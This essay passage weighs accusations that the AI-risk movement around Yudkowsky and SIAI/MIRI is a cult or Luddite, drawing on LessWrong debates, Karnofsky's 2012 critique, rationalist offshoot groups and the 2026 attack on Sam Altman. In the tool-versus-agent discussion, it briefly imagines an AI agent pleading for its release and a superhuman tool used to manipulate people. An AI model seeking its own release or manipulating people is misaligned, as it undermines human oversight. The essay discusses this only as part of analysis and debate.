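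Horgan doesn't describe anyone controlling anyone else. The audience in San Jose invited a sceptic and laughed at his joke about becoming a cosmic computer on drugs. His complaints that AI uses too much energy, takes people's jobs and helps governments spy on them would be just as serious if Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had never heard of the Singularity. His main targets want to build AI quickly, which Yudkowsky wants to prevent. Of the groups Horgan criticises, the closest to the safety camp is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He accuses it of giving the billionaires "intellectual cover".

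Many sociologists of religion say "new religious movement" instead of "cult" because "cult" has become an insult. Reason's *Cult Country* (2021) describes one attempt at a neutral definition, in which a living charismatic leader holds a cult together, while other religions rely on established rituals and doctrines. The article points out that a few harmless high-school occultists might then count as a cult, while Scientology arguably stopped being one years ago. LessWrong in 2010 may well have met this definition, since Yudkowsky founded the site and his essays drew many of its readers, but that would show only that a lot of people admired him.

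The charge matters when it means that a group harms people. Critics of such groups usually look for some of these features:

- a leader whom members may not criticise;
- isolation from people outside the group;
- control over members' work, homes, relationships or sleep;
- penalties for leaving, such as threats or the loss of every friend;
- demands for money that members cannot easily refuse.

These traits come in degrees. Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, thinks people associate five to ten traits with cults, start to find a group "cult-y" when it has three or four, and don't always distinguish it from a group that has them all. One trait he names is a set of strongly held beliefs that most of society doesn't share, which he says the rationality community (the people around LessWrong) obviously has. The list above omits it because every minority with a new idea has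 it, including those that turn out to be right.

### Why Yudkowsky expected groups to become cults

In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (December 2007), Yudkowsky argued that a group can become cultish without a bad idea or a wicked leader. People naturally favour their own side, look up to whoever is in charge, and grow keener on an idea each time their friends praise it. Any group with an unusual goal will therefore drift towards cultishness unless its members constantly resist, just as a house in a hot climate stays cool only while the air conditioner is running. He added that calling the cause "rationality" doesn't help, and pointed to an earlier group that had praised reason and objective reality and still become rather like a cult.

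If he was right, SIAI could not answer the charge by saying that its cause was good or its supporters were clever. It would have to show what it was doing to avoid becoming a cult. His theory also implies that critics who find that a group has become cultish learn little about whether its beliefs are true, since groups with true beliefs and groups with false ones tend to become cultish in the same way.

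When a leader teaches his followers about cults, they may conclude that they are immune, but a group can still become a cult even if its leader writes well about the subject.

In *Cultish Countercultishness*, posted later the same month, Yudkowsky discussed people who are nervous about joining a cult. He agreed that it makes sense to be warier of a flying-saucer cult than of libertarians, who have no reputation for depriving recruits of sleep. People who arrange to have their bodies frozen after death have no such reputation either, but they still make newcomers nervous. He suspected that the newcomers were really afraid of being alone in disagreeing with everybody else. Someone with that fear might reject a true idea because few people hold it, and would call this caution.

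He has a point, but a newcomer can't always tell which unusual groups are harmless, and a little nervousness does much less harm than several years in a bad one.

### The criticism of August 2010

In August 2010 a LessWrong member posting as multifoliaterose published *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. It argued that when people with little credibility talk about human extinction, listeners become less willing to think about it, whether or not the speakers are right, so SIAI might be increasing the danger it wanted to reduce. The poster was particularly worried about Yudkowsky, because his claims about the importance of his own work sounded so implausible to outsiders. The post suggested that donors withhold money until SIAI's staff took more care over how they sounded.

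The argument soon moved from how Yudkowsky sounded to whether he was right about his own importance. In an exchange under a follow-up post, multifoliaterose put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical part in a successful Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. Yudkowsky replied, with some exasperation, that nobody could justify so small a number. He was surely right, because a person can wildly overestimate his own importance and still have a better chance than that.

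It is hard to identify anything SIAI changed because of the post. In 2014 the post's author added a note saying that it had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, and that the criticisms no longer applied to MIRI. The debate is better evidence about the first item on the list, because a member had told people on Yudkowsky's own site to stop funding him, and the post stayed up.

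In a July 2010 post on LessWrong, a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known that it could exist and had not done enough to bring it about, since the prospect of punishment would have given them a reason to help. The idea, now known as Roko's basilisk, is roughly comparable to threatening people with hell for not donating enough. Yudkowsky deleted the post, berated Roko and banned discussion of the subject on the site until 2015. He later said that he had never thought the argument worked, that he had been angry because Roko had published something Roko himself considered harmful to read, and that deleting the post had been a mistake because it made the idea famous.

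The ban is the best evidence that Yudkowsky had the kind of power that worries people about cult leaders. He decided on his own what several thousand people could discuss, and the ban lasted five years. But it covered one strange thought experiment, and in the following months members of the site argued freely about whether he was deluded, whether Goertzel had refuted him, and whether SIAI could show its reasoning.

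### "A doomsday cult"

The cult comparison came up again in April 2012, when a LessWrong regular asked in *against “AI risk”* (2012) why SIAI and the site concentrated so heavily on one disaster, a runaway AI, when humanity might also suffer from engineered diseases, nanotechnology, a terrible war, or copied minds competing one another into poverty. The writer said that the focus sometimes gave "the impression of being a doomsday cult", and wondered whether any such cult had ever told people that doom was probably coming but that nobody was sure how.

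Carl Shulman, who had researched many of the alternatives himself, gave the main reply. He thought engineered diseases were less likely than AI to cause human extinction, and far less neglected, since they already had the attention of governments and Bill Gates. Experts on nuclear winter had told him that even a global nuclear war would be very unlikely to cause extinction. He considered copied minds a form of AI. Other readers challenged parts of his reply. When he said that civilisation would very probably recover from a collapse, one of them pointed out that earlier generations had already used up the coal and oil that were easy to reach, and asked which experts he had in mind.

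Shulman's reasons are ordinary ones, like those someone might give for studying one disease rather than another. A person who had picked AI because of a prophecy would not have needed to look into supervolcanoes first. But the answer was "Yes" when the poster then asked whether a newcomer reading SIAI's public material would conclude that the group cared about only a narrow range of scenarios.

The exchange seems to have changed very little. Someone proposed replacing the term "AI risk" with "Threats and Opportunities Associated With Profound Sociotechnological Change", but people kept using "AI risk".

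### Karnofsky's evaluation

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, made the most thorough criticism after donors kept asking it to assess SIAI. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why the evaluator would not recommend SIAI. He published the piece on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it.

In the first of his three main objections to SIAI's argument, Karnofsky imagined that SIAI had built a superhuman AI with goals it believed to be friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. He cited a comment by Wei Dai, another LessWrong member, that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and then discover that the proof, or its definition of security, was wrong. Cryptographers have had decades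 to learn from such mistakes, whereas SIAI expected only one attempt.

Karnofsky's second objection was that SIAI ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps finds the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would carry out the action it judged best. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always choose to build a tool instead of an agent, and that the tool would be far safer. He argued that SIAI, by assuming that any advanced AI must be an agent, was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

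He also thought that SIAI's scenario required a sudden jump from today's specialised programs to a machine that surpasses people at everything. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He was less impressed by some common objections, such as the claims that advanced AI is too far away to matter or would not be very powerful. He said he would have found SIAI's case strong if those had been the only objections.

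Yudkowsky replied that summer. His main answer on tools was that Google Maps is safe partly because drivers already know what a good route looks like. A machine asked for something much harder, such as a plan to cure a disease, might produce a plan that nobody could check. The machine would have to select which of the plan's consequences to mention, and doing that well would require knowledge of what people care about, which is much of the Friendly AI problem.

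In the comments on *against "AI risk"*, one reader had already imagined running the same program both as an agent that pleads for its release and as a tool that gives unbiased answers about whether to release it. The agent would have to contradict the tool and so give itself away. The poster replied that a person with a superhuman tool could still use it to manipulate everyone else.

Developers have since built agents as well as tools. Karnofsky had partly considered this possibility, because SIAI's supporters had told him that people racing for power would build agents. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendliness, so the remedy was better security.

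Karnofsky's criticisms of SIAI as an organisation have more to do with cults than these objections do. SIAI's supporters seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people. Karnofsky had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, but he didn't think they proved this, any more than enjoyable essays about basketball would prove that their author could play. He expected people with unusual insight into reasoning to have more impressive achievements. He thought the supporters' belief in their own judgement made them too selective about whom they hired and whose advice they took. When SIAI failed to persuade outsiders, it often seemed to conclude that they were bad at reasoning, rather than asking whether its arguments needed work.

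Members can read and talk to anyone they like, but they stop counting an outsider's disagreement as evidence. This habit is a mild form of isolation and probably the most cult-like thing Karnofsky found. A group can fall into it without anyone ordering it.

His other complaints suggest bad management. Somebody stole $118,803 from SIAI in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080, and he had seen no satisfactory public account of what happened. He found few clear goals against which to measure the institute's progress. It also seemed to spend most of its time on blog posts and rationality training, and little on AI.

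Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. SIAI had already begun to publish monthly progress reports and a strategic plan. In 2012 it spun off its rationality training as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a move already under way before Karnofsky wrote. The institute then stopped running the Singularity Summit and, as MIRI, concentrated on mathematical research. This narrower programme dealt with his complaint that its activities had little to do with its goals, though how much of the change he caused is unclear. The institute did not adopt his view on tools and agents.

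SIAI's director endorsed many of Karnofsky's complaints before he published them, and its members debated the rest with him in public, which a group that put its leaders beyond criticism would not have done. Karnofsky had expected this response, writing that SIAI's staff and supporters would "overwhelmingly rather hear the whole truth" than have him spare their feelings. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that began to fund MIRI in 2016.

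### Money, control and leaving

SIAI asked for money, as charities do, but some of its supporters made a worrying argument for giving it. They told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success made SIAI a good investment. Anyone can use this argument to demand any amount from anybody by promising a large enough result. Karnofsky considered it a form of "Pascal's Mugging", Yudkowsky's name for a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless he is given five dollars. According to Karnofsky, the most prominent people at SIAI, including Yudkowsky, agreed that it was a bad argument. The career network's appeal for a share of its members' income was closer to a tithe, but people could ignore it and still read LessWrong for free.

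There is little evidence that SIAI controlled its supporters' lives, and many of them knew it only as a website. Hanson and Goertzel rejected its central claims and went on debating with its leaders for years. Torres, who wrote about the future alongside well-known transhumanists in the early 2010s, has since left the movement, now describes themself as an "ardent apostate", and has built a career on attacking it.

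People inside the movement also disagree about who is endangering the world, yet they still socialize with each other, whereas a cult would presumably exclude one side. For *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Religion News Service interviewed Ozy Brennan, a writer in the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community. Brennan has friends at the AI company Anthropic and also knows people who consider Anthropic part of the problem. At some parties Brennan attends, about half the guests believe that the others are "driving humanity extinct".

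Someone whose friends, housemates and employer all belong to one circle has a lot to lose by falling out with it, even if nobody intends to punish them. The same is true in small towns and at some universities. This dependence makes people easier to exploit if a bad leader comes along, and critics say roughly this happened in several of the smaller groups.

### The groups that went wrong

The worst case is a group that outsiders call the Zizians, after the blogger Ziz LaSota. Its members don't use the name and deny having a clear leader. Reports have linked the group to six violent deaths in the United States, three in 2022 and three in 2025. Federal prosecutors say it is associated with people of interest in the murders of four of those six: a landlord in California, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, and the parents of one member in Pennsylvania. These are accusations, and a link to the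 group does not establish what any particular member did.

The Zizians came out of the rationalist community, but their views are not those of SIAI. They combine anarchism and veganism with a theory that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting interests. They also turned against the institutions they came from. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others who were protesting in robes and masks outside a CFAR event. A critic could still fairly say that the community attracted these people and gave them some of their ideas.

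In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 essay in Asterisk, Brennan counted "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs, two of which ended up dealing with demons. The journalist Ian Leslie, summarising the essay, mentions Black Lotus and Leverage Research, whose staff went through intense "debugging" of their minds that he compares to Scientology. If that description is right, Leverage controlled its members much more than anyone has shown that SIAI did. Leslie also says that one person in the Zizian case had never met LaSota and only read her blog, so a person can apparently come under a group's influence without being isolated by it or living under its rules.

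Brennan wanted to know why some rationalist groups go wrong and others don't. Part of the answer, according to a passage quoted by the news aggregator Ground News, is that groups tend to work well when they are learning to program, writing papers for general publication or building a giant dome in the desert, and badly when they spend their time on very long conversations about psychology, especially the group's own. Builders can see that they have made a mistake when a dome falls down. A group has no similar way to test a theory about which of its members has a damaged mind, so the most confident person in the room may well win the argument. Karnofsky had complained about the same lack of feedback at SIAI in 2012, although there it produced weak arguments and bad bookkeeping.

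Brennan has also suggested that the community draws on what sociologists call the "cultic milieu", people who distrust authority, like to work things out for themselves and enjoy knowing secrets. Such people are drawn to ideas that respectable society rejects, whether or not the ideas are correct. So it would not be surprising if some of them joined because of an interest in AI and then became interested in demons.

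This explanation is plausible, and it makes strange offshoots weaker evidence about the forecast than they seem. A true idea that respectable people rejected would attract the same crowd. The offshoots are still some evidence about the movement. Half a dozen sounds like a lot for a community of its size, though nobody seems to have counted how many small groups it has formed altogether. Its members had read more about bias and cults than almost anyone, and this didn't protect them. People who expect the world to end soon may also put up with treatment from a leader that they would otherwise refuse, because their own comfort seems unimportant by comparison. Anyone who runs an organisation devoted to AI risk therefore has a reason to keep work, housing and friendship further apart than many have.

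### The attack on Sam Altman

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Nobody was hurt. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press report, the authorities say he was carrying a document that warned of "impending extinction" and threatened executives at several AI companies.

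In May, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, and he also faces federal charges. In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they suspected might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). In July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). No court had yet ruled on the charges.

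On the day of the attack, Marc Andreessen, who had argued in a 2023 essay that AI would save the world, wrote on X that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence. He attached a photograph of Charles Manson.

There were some grounds for drawing a connection. RNS reports that Moreno-Gama had called himself an "AI safetyist" on a podcast in January, cited Yudkowsky's influence, and mused in an online chat about violence against technology leaders. But there is little evidence that he belonged to any group. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, said that he had no role there. He had joined its forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

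Manson is a poor comparison to Yudkowsky. He lived with his followers and controlled them, and a jury convicted him of murder for sending them to kill. Nobody has alleged that Yudkowsky knew Moreno-Gama or gave him instructions. American law also generally protects speakers who do not intend to provoke imminent violence.

Safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction", because if many companies and countries can build the machine, injuring the head of one company doesn't stop it from being built. He also put some of the blame for the attack on the accelerationists, people who want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. That is only a little better than what Andreessen had done, since both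 men blamed their opponents for the actions of a stranger whose lawyer says he was psychotic.

Condemnations alone are weak evidence, because a movement that secretly approved of violence would issue them too. These are more convincing because the people who issued them were already asking for legislation. Moreno-Gama's lawyer says that his client had been publicly advocating peaceful measures. If so, Moreno-Gama had heard that part of the message, and it was not enough to stop whatever happened in April.

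Warnings of extinction may well make such attacks more likely. Most people who hear that a company may kill everyone will write to their representative or do nothing, but a large enough audience will include a few who are violent or ill. Animal-rights campaigners and opponents of abortion have the same problem, and the arson and murder committed by some of them don't settle whether animals suffer or when a human life begins. The fear is also not confined to one group. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) quotes what Altman wrote after the attack: "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified."

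How much responsibility Yudkowsky bears depends partly on whether he is right. A doctor who warns a town about a real epidemic has not done wrong if one frightened resident attacks a stranger, though she should choose her words with that resident in mind. If there is no epidemic and she should have known it, she has frightened people needlessly and bears much more responsibility. Andreessen's post assumes the warning is false when it calls it the creed of an apocalypse cult.

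## The charge of Luddism

The last charge, Luddism, concerns the warnings' effect on technology. The English Luddites were mostly skilled textile workers, and many had worked with machines all their lives. They broke stocking frames and shearing frames because employers were using them to cut wages, sell shoddy goods and replace trained men with cheaper ones. According to Brookings' *We Should All Be Luddites*, they feared what the machines would do to people's lives, rather than the machines themselves, and cared about who set the terms of the change.

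The modern insult leaves out most of this. "Luddite" now means someone who fears technology or someone who obstructs it, and a person can easily do either without doing the other.

### Bill Joy and relinquishment

In April 2000, Wired published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. Only large governments had been able to build nuclear bombs, which require complicated engineering and hard-to-get materials. Joy feared that the new technologies would require much less, and that a single madman might one day use them to do comparable damage. He also expected computers to become more intelligent than people.

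His remedy was relinquishment, which meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies, even if they had to give up some kinds of knowledge. He saw the atomic scientists as a warning, because they had created an enormous problem very quickly and their project had then gained a momentum of its own. He also wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and refuse harmful work.

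Some critics called this neo-Luddism. Joy had made the charge easy to make by quoting Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Joy thought the bombings insane and agreed that Kaczynski was a Luddite, but he said that the label did not refute Kaczynski's argument. He was right, and calling Joy a Luddite does not refute Joy's argument either.

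The better objections were about whether relinquishment would work and what benefits people would lose. Kurzweil asked whether we should tell millions of cancer patients that we were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the technology. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that a ban on advanced AI was certain to fail, because developers could hide the work and the same program can serve peaceful and military purposes. He thought an oath would do no better, because governments would press scientists to break it, profits would tempt them, and many would not know in advance which work was harmful. Instead, McGinnis wanted people to develop friendly AI faster than other kinds.

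In 2000, Yudkowsky sided with Joy's opponents, and his principle of Nonsuppression forbade obstructing even nanotechnology. Ten years later, Joy's essay was on the reading list for SIAI's Singularity Summit. Reynolds (2010) noted in *The futures that don't need us, that didn't happen* that it was the only cautious text on the list. A Luddite organisation would presumably have included more such texts.

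### Neo-Luddites with a new religion

The computer scientist Eray Özkural applied the label to SIAI's successor, MIRI, and its allies anyway. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, summarises his polemics. In a 2016 blog post, he accused MIRI of publishing pseudo-intellectual nonsense for money and of inspiring "half-scammy organizations" such as the Future of Life Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. In a Medium essay the next year, he called such groups neo-Luddites who were trying to create a new religion and "preserve the establishment".

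Özkural thought that the campaign for beneficial AI had three parts: a plot by America's financial elite to take over the world, a totalitarian answer to a practically non-existent risk, and Luddism. By Luddism he meant "preventing AI technology from being developed by anyone they do not like". This is a complaint about monopoly, and it has some basis, because SIAI hoped to build the decisive machine itself before anyone careless did. But "Luddism" is the wrong word for it, because the Luddites smashed shearing frames and did not try to monopolize them.

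Özkural also found it ridiculous to compare AI with nuclear war. If the comparison were sound, he argued, it should lead to international bans on AI, which would end the hope of technological immortality. His argument doesn't show that AI is safe, but he predicted his opponents' position rather well. In 2023 a large group of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and two years later Yudkowsky published a book calling for a ban much like the one Özkural had described.

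Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that people who wanted to extract money from the public would hardly have chosen such an obscure subject and researched it for years. That answers the accusation of fraud but not the one of Luddism. They come closer to answering the second when they respond to another writer, who had called people who fear superhuman intelligence "anti-merit, anti-progress". They say that an intelligence that seriously harms humanity isn't progress. This is true, but that writer doesn't expect it to harm anyone, so the reply works only for readers who already take the danger seriously. The survey is also less neutral than its title suggests. Yampolskiy works on AI safety himself, and he and Ambartsoumean sort the sceptics' arguments by the kind of mistake they find in them.

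### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used to give an annual prize to people it accused of obstructing innovation. *The 2015 ITIF Luddite Award Nominees* (ITIF, 2015) lists ten candidates, including campaigners against genetically modified food and "alarmists" about AI. It describes Ned Ludd as an Englishman who led a movement, although historians generally think the Luddites made him up.

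After a month of public voting, ITIF (2016) gave its Luddite Award to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had warned that AI could spell doom for humanity. Its president, Robert Atkinson, singled out Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking for "feverish hand-wringing". Bolton (2016) reported in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* that the foundation admitted the two men were not really Luddites. But it argued that alarm distracts people from the benefits of AI and might discourage governments and companies from funding research.

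That prediction has done badly. Investment in AI has grown enormously since 2016, while the warnings have become louder. Some of the money arrived because of the warnings. Musk helped to found OpenAI in December 2015, the month of the nominations, partly because he feared what other people's AI might do. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention that his public worrying may have sped up AI research by making the field more interesting. If so, a critic could reasonably blame the alarmists for hastening what they feared, but couldn't call that Luddism.

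The award had also covered very different kinds of behaviour. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* recalls that the main winners for 2014 were the American states that stopped Tesla, Musk's car company, from selling directly to customers. A year later, Musk was himself accused of Luddism. The states' rules protected car dealers from a new competitor, which is at least somewhat like the protection the original Luddites wanted, whereas Hawking had no job to protect from a superintelligence.

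A writer at Gizmodo Australia could see why most of the nominees for ITIF's Luddite Award were on the list but was "perturbed" to find the people worried about AI there. The complaint against them concerned an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had organised in January 2015. ITIF worried that they would cause a shortage of AI research, but the letter asked for more research into making AI reliable and beneficial, and Musk gave $10 million to fund some of it.

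ACM Ubiquity objected that not all innovation is good. The award's name was persuasive only if people overlooked this obvious point. People who oppose leaded petrol, for example, oppose an innovation, but whether their opposition is Luddism or good sense depends on how lead affects children.

### Thiel's Antichrist

In September 2025 Peter Thiel began a series of four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, and someone leaked recordings to journalists. In the first lecture, on 15 September, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer," he added, meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. He thought that in the 17th or 18th century the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist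 Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* pointed out that Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky.

In his second lecture on the Antichrist, Peter Thiel called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and said that they "argue for world government to stop science" (Reason, 2025). He seems to have meant that they foreshadow or help the Antichrist, rather than that one of them is the Antichrist. Fortune (2026) similarly describes his legionnaires as people who want to halt or tightly control technology for the sake of safety.

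Thiel's theology rests on an argument about world government and stagnation. The magazine Arc reports that he treats the choice between one world and none as the same question as "antichrist or Armageddon". *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes his view that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety but deliver a stagnant global state, and that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. On this view, anyone who frightens people about AI helps the Antichrist in two ways, by giving people a reason to accept a world government and by removing the best means of escaping it.

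The worry about world government deserves an answer even from people who don't expect an Antichrist. An authority strong enough to stop AI research in every country could do many other things too, and nobody could escape it by moving abroad. Hanson, who is not a theologian, had the same worry. But a treaty with inspectors falls far short of a world state. Countries already have such treaties for nuclear materials and chemical weapons, and they remain separate countries. Thiel's threshold for world government is very low. According to SpaceDaily, he sees its beginnings in tax treaties and financial surveillance, and complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money".

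The second half depends on AI turning out well. If Yudkowsky is right, building it quickly is not an escape from anything.

"All science" is also wrong. Yudkowsky wants to stop one line of research, and Arc notes elsewhere that he founded SIAI hoping to bring on the Singularity. He answered Thiel in a statement quoted by Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, saying he understood that authorities in several Christian denominations had found Thiel's view of AI regulation incompatible with conventional Christian belief. Supporters of Friendly AI had spent 20 years hearing that their views were apocalyptic religion in disguise, and now they faced a critic whose own argument was openly apocalyptic.

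### Whether wanting the machine later is an answer

SIAI's supporters usually answered the charge by pointing out that they wanted superintelligence. In a 2011 LessWrong exchange, one member called concern about AI a particularly lethal form of Luddism because it appealed to people who used to love technology. He thought that at best it would leave fewer people willing to work on real progress, and at worst it would lead to regulation that ended progress. He also thought that conditions at the time were unusually favourable to progress and might not stay so. Going slowly, he argued, meant betting the future of intelligent life on those conditions lasting, and he knew of no evidence that they would.

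Another member replied that SIAI opposed only work on general AI that ignored friendliness, and had nothing against cheap energy, better medicine, better software or nanotechnology. He suggested that the real Luddites of the age were the music and publishing industries. The critic, who also disliked what those industries were doing with copyright, agreed. He said he would think much better of SIAI if it officially adopted the position its defender had described.

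The defender had offered Michael Anissimov's enthusiastic blog posts about nanotechnology as evidence. Someone who was apparently Anissimov himself then said that nanotechnology in human hands was a bad idea, and that he wrote about it only to attract readers who thought it important. He said it would be nothing but a disaster without a friendly superintelligence to manage it. This gave the critic some reason to think that the list of unwelcome technologies had more than one entry.

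The defender's other evidence was better. He quoted an old mailing-list message in which Yudkowsky argued that solving Friendly AI would probably solve the problem of nanotechnology too, whereas solving nanotechnology first would probably make the problem of AI much worse. Yudkowsky said he was concerned with the best order for solving the two, not with which was more dangerous.

Bostrom generalized this kind of reasoning into a principle he called differential technological development. He assumed that if research continues, people will eventually invent almost everything that can be invented. Trying to prevent a technology forever is then futile, but people may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should slow down technologies that increase the risk of extinction and speed up those that protect against it.

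If building a superintelligent machine takes 15 years and learning how to make one safe takes 20 (both figures are invented), people will have a machine they can't control for five years, and they might not survive that long. Delaying the machine by five years would close the gap, and so would finishing the safety work five years sooner. Either way the machine still gets built, whereas Joy wanted some technologies not to be built at all.

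Nobody knows whether the safety work would take 20 years. If it takes 200, finishing it before building AI amounts to a ban for everyone now alive, even if the person recommending this sincerely wants only to change the order of the work.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, didn't see caution about AI as opposed to building it. In 2016 he and Allan Dafoe answered a complaint that pessimists forget the benefits of AI. They wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that, by the same reasoning, nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are forgetting the benefits of cheap electricity. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell said that accusing AI researchers of Luddism was like accusing nuclear engineers of it for insisting on controlling the reaction.

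This is a good answer to ITIF. The physicists who started the first reactor in 1942 put control rods in it, and nobody thought they disliked physics. Russell has also remarked that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it building bridges. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes this as a reason for calm, arguing that engineers will naturally make AI safe as they go. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy take it as a reason for deliberate safety work. Their reading is more convincing, because bridge-builders can rely on centuries of practice and the lessons of many collapsed bridges, and Russell's worry was that AI researchers had no equivalent.

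But his engineers want to run a reactor. The comparison applies less well to someone who thinks that no control rod design works and that no reactor should therefore be built anywhere.

### From safety work to a ban

One reply to the charge of Luddism is that people who worry about AI want it to be built. This reply fits some of them much better than others, because they now ask for quite different things.

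- **Safety work alongside development.** Researchers build more capable systems and study how to make them safe at the same time. Goertzel, who objected to halting the work, held this view in 2010, and so in effect did the signatories of the 2015 letter.
- **Safety first.** Nobody should build a superintelligent machine until somebody knows how to make it safe. This was SIAI's position in 2010. It hoped to persuade researchers and did not rely on governments to force them.
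- **A temporary pause.** Everybody stops for a fixed period. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk and Russell both signed it. The laboratories carried on.
- **A ban.** Governments forbid the work everywhere, with no date for starting again. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, MIRI's president, ask for this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

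A pause and a ban differ mainly in what ends them. A six-month pause ends after six months, even if nobody has learned anything. Yudkowsky and Soares would let work resume only when people knew how to do it safely, and they don't expect that soon. They mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. They argue that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, every human will die.

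They want an international treaty under which inspectors would monitor any large collection of advanced chips, and they suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They also want to outlaw research that makes AI more efficient, because it would let people do more with chips that escaped inspection. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike.

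The old reply still seems to hold, because Yudkowsky opposes only AI that nobody has made safe, and he and Soares favour most other technology, including biotechnology that would make people more intelligent. But although his principle has hardly changed, it now rules out far more research. In 2010 it ruled out a handful of small projects, including Goertzel's, and today it rules out the main business of several of the world's largest companies.

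Some of the burden would also fall on other technologies. In 2011 SIAI's defender could say that medicine and cheap energy had nothing to do with the dispute. Scientists in those fields now use AI and large numbers of the same chips, so inspectors would have to distinguish harmless uses from forbidden ones. McGinnis had raised this difficulty about all such agreements.

The accusation has become more accurate over time. It was plainly false of Yudkowsky when he wanted a Singularity as soon as possible, and mostly false of SIAI in 2010. A treaty enforced, as a last resort, by bombing data centers somewhat resembles the Luddites' breaking of textile machines, though governments would be acting under a law they had agreed to. The resemblance doesn't show that the treaty would be a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares believe they are trying to save everyone's life, whereas the Luddites were trying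 to protect their wages and their trade.

### Builders who want to go slower

By 2026 some of the people building AI were asking for a slower pace. In July the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" made this request from inside the industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate the speed of its progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

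Of the four positions, this lies between safety work alongside development and a pause. Nobody can sensibly say that Amodei fears technology as such. Reynolds observed in 2010, with Joy in mind, that people take a warning more seriously when it comes from somebody whose outlook would lead them to expect the opposite, and Amodei benefits from the same effect. But he also runs one of the leading companies, which have less to lose if everybody slows down together than companies trying to catch up. His warning could therefore serve his company's interests, a possibility Özkural would have recognised.

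A slowdown also has prominent opponents. At the end of September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to an AP report. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over concerns about safety and security. He disagreed with Amodei about whether companies need to slow down together. Amodei worries that a company that delays alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. Neither man's position has much to do with liking or disliking machines.

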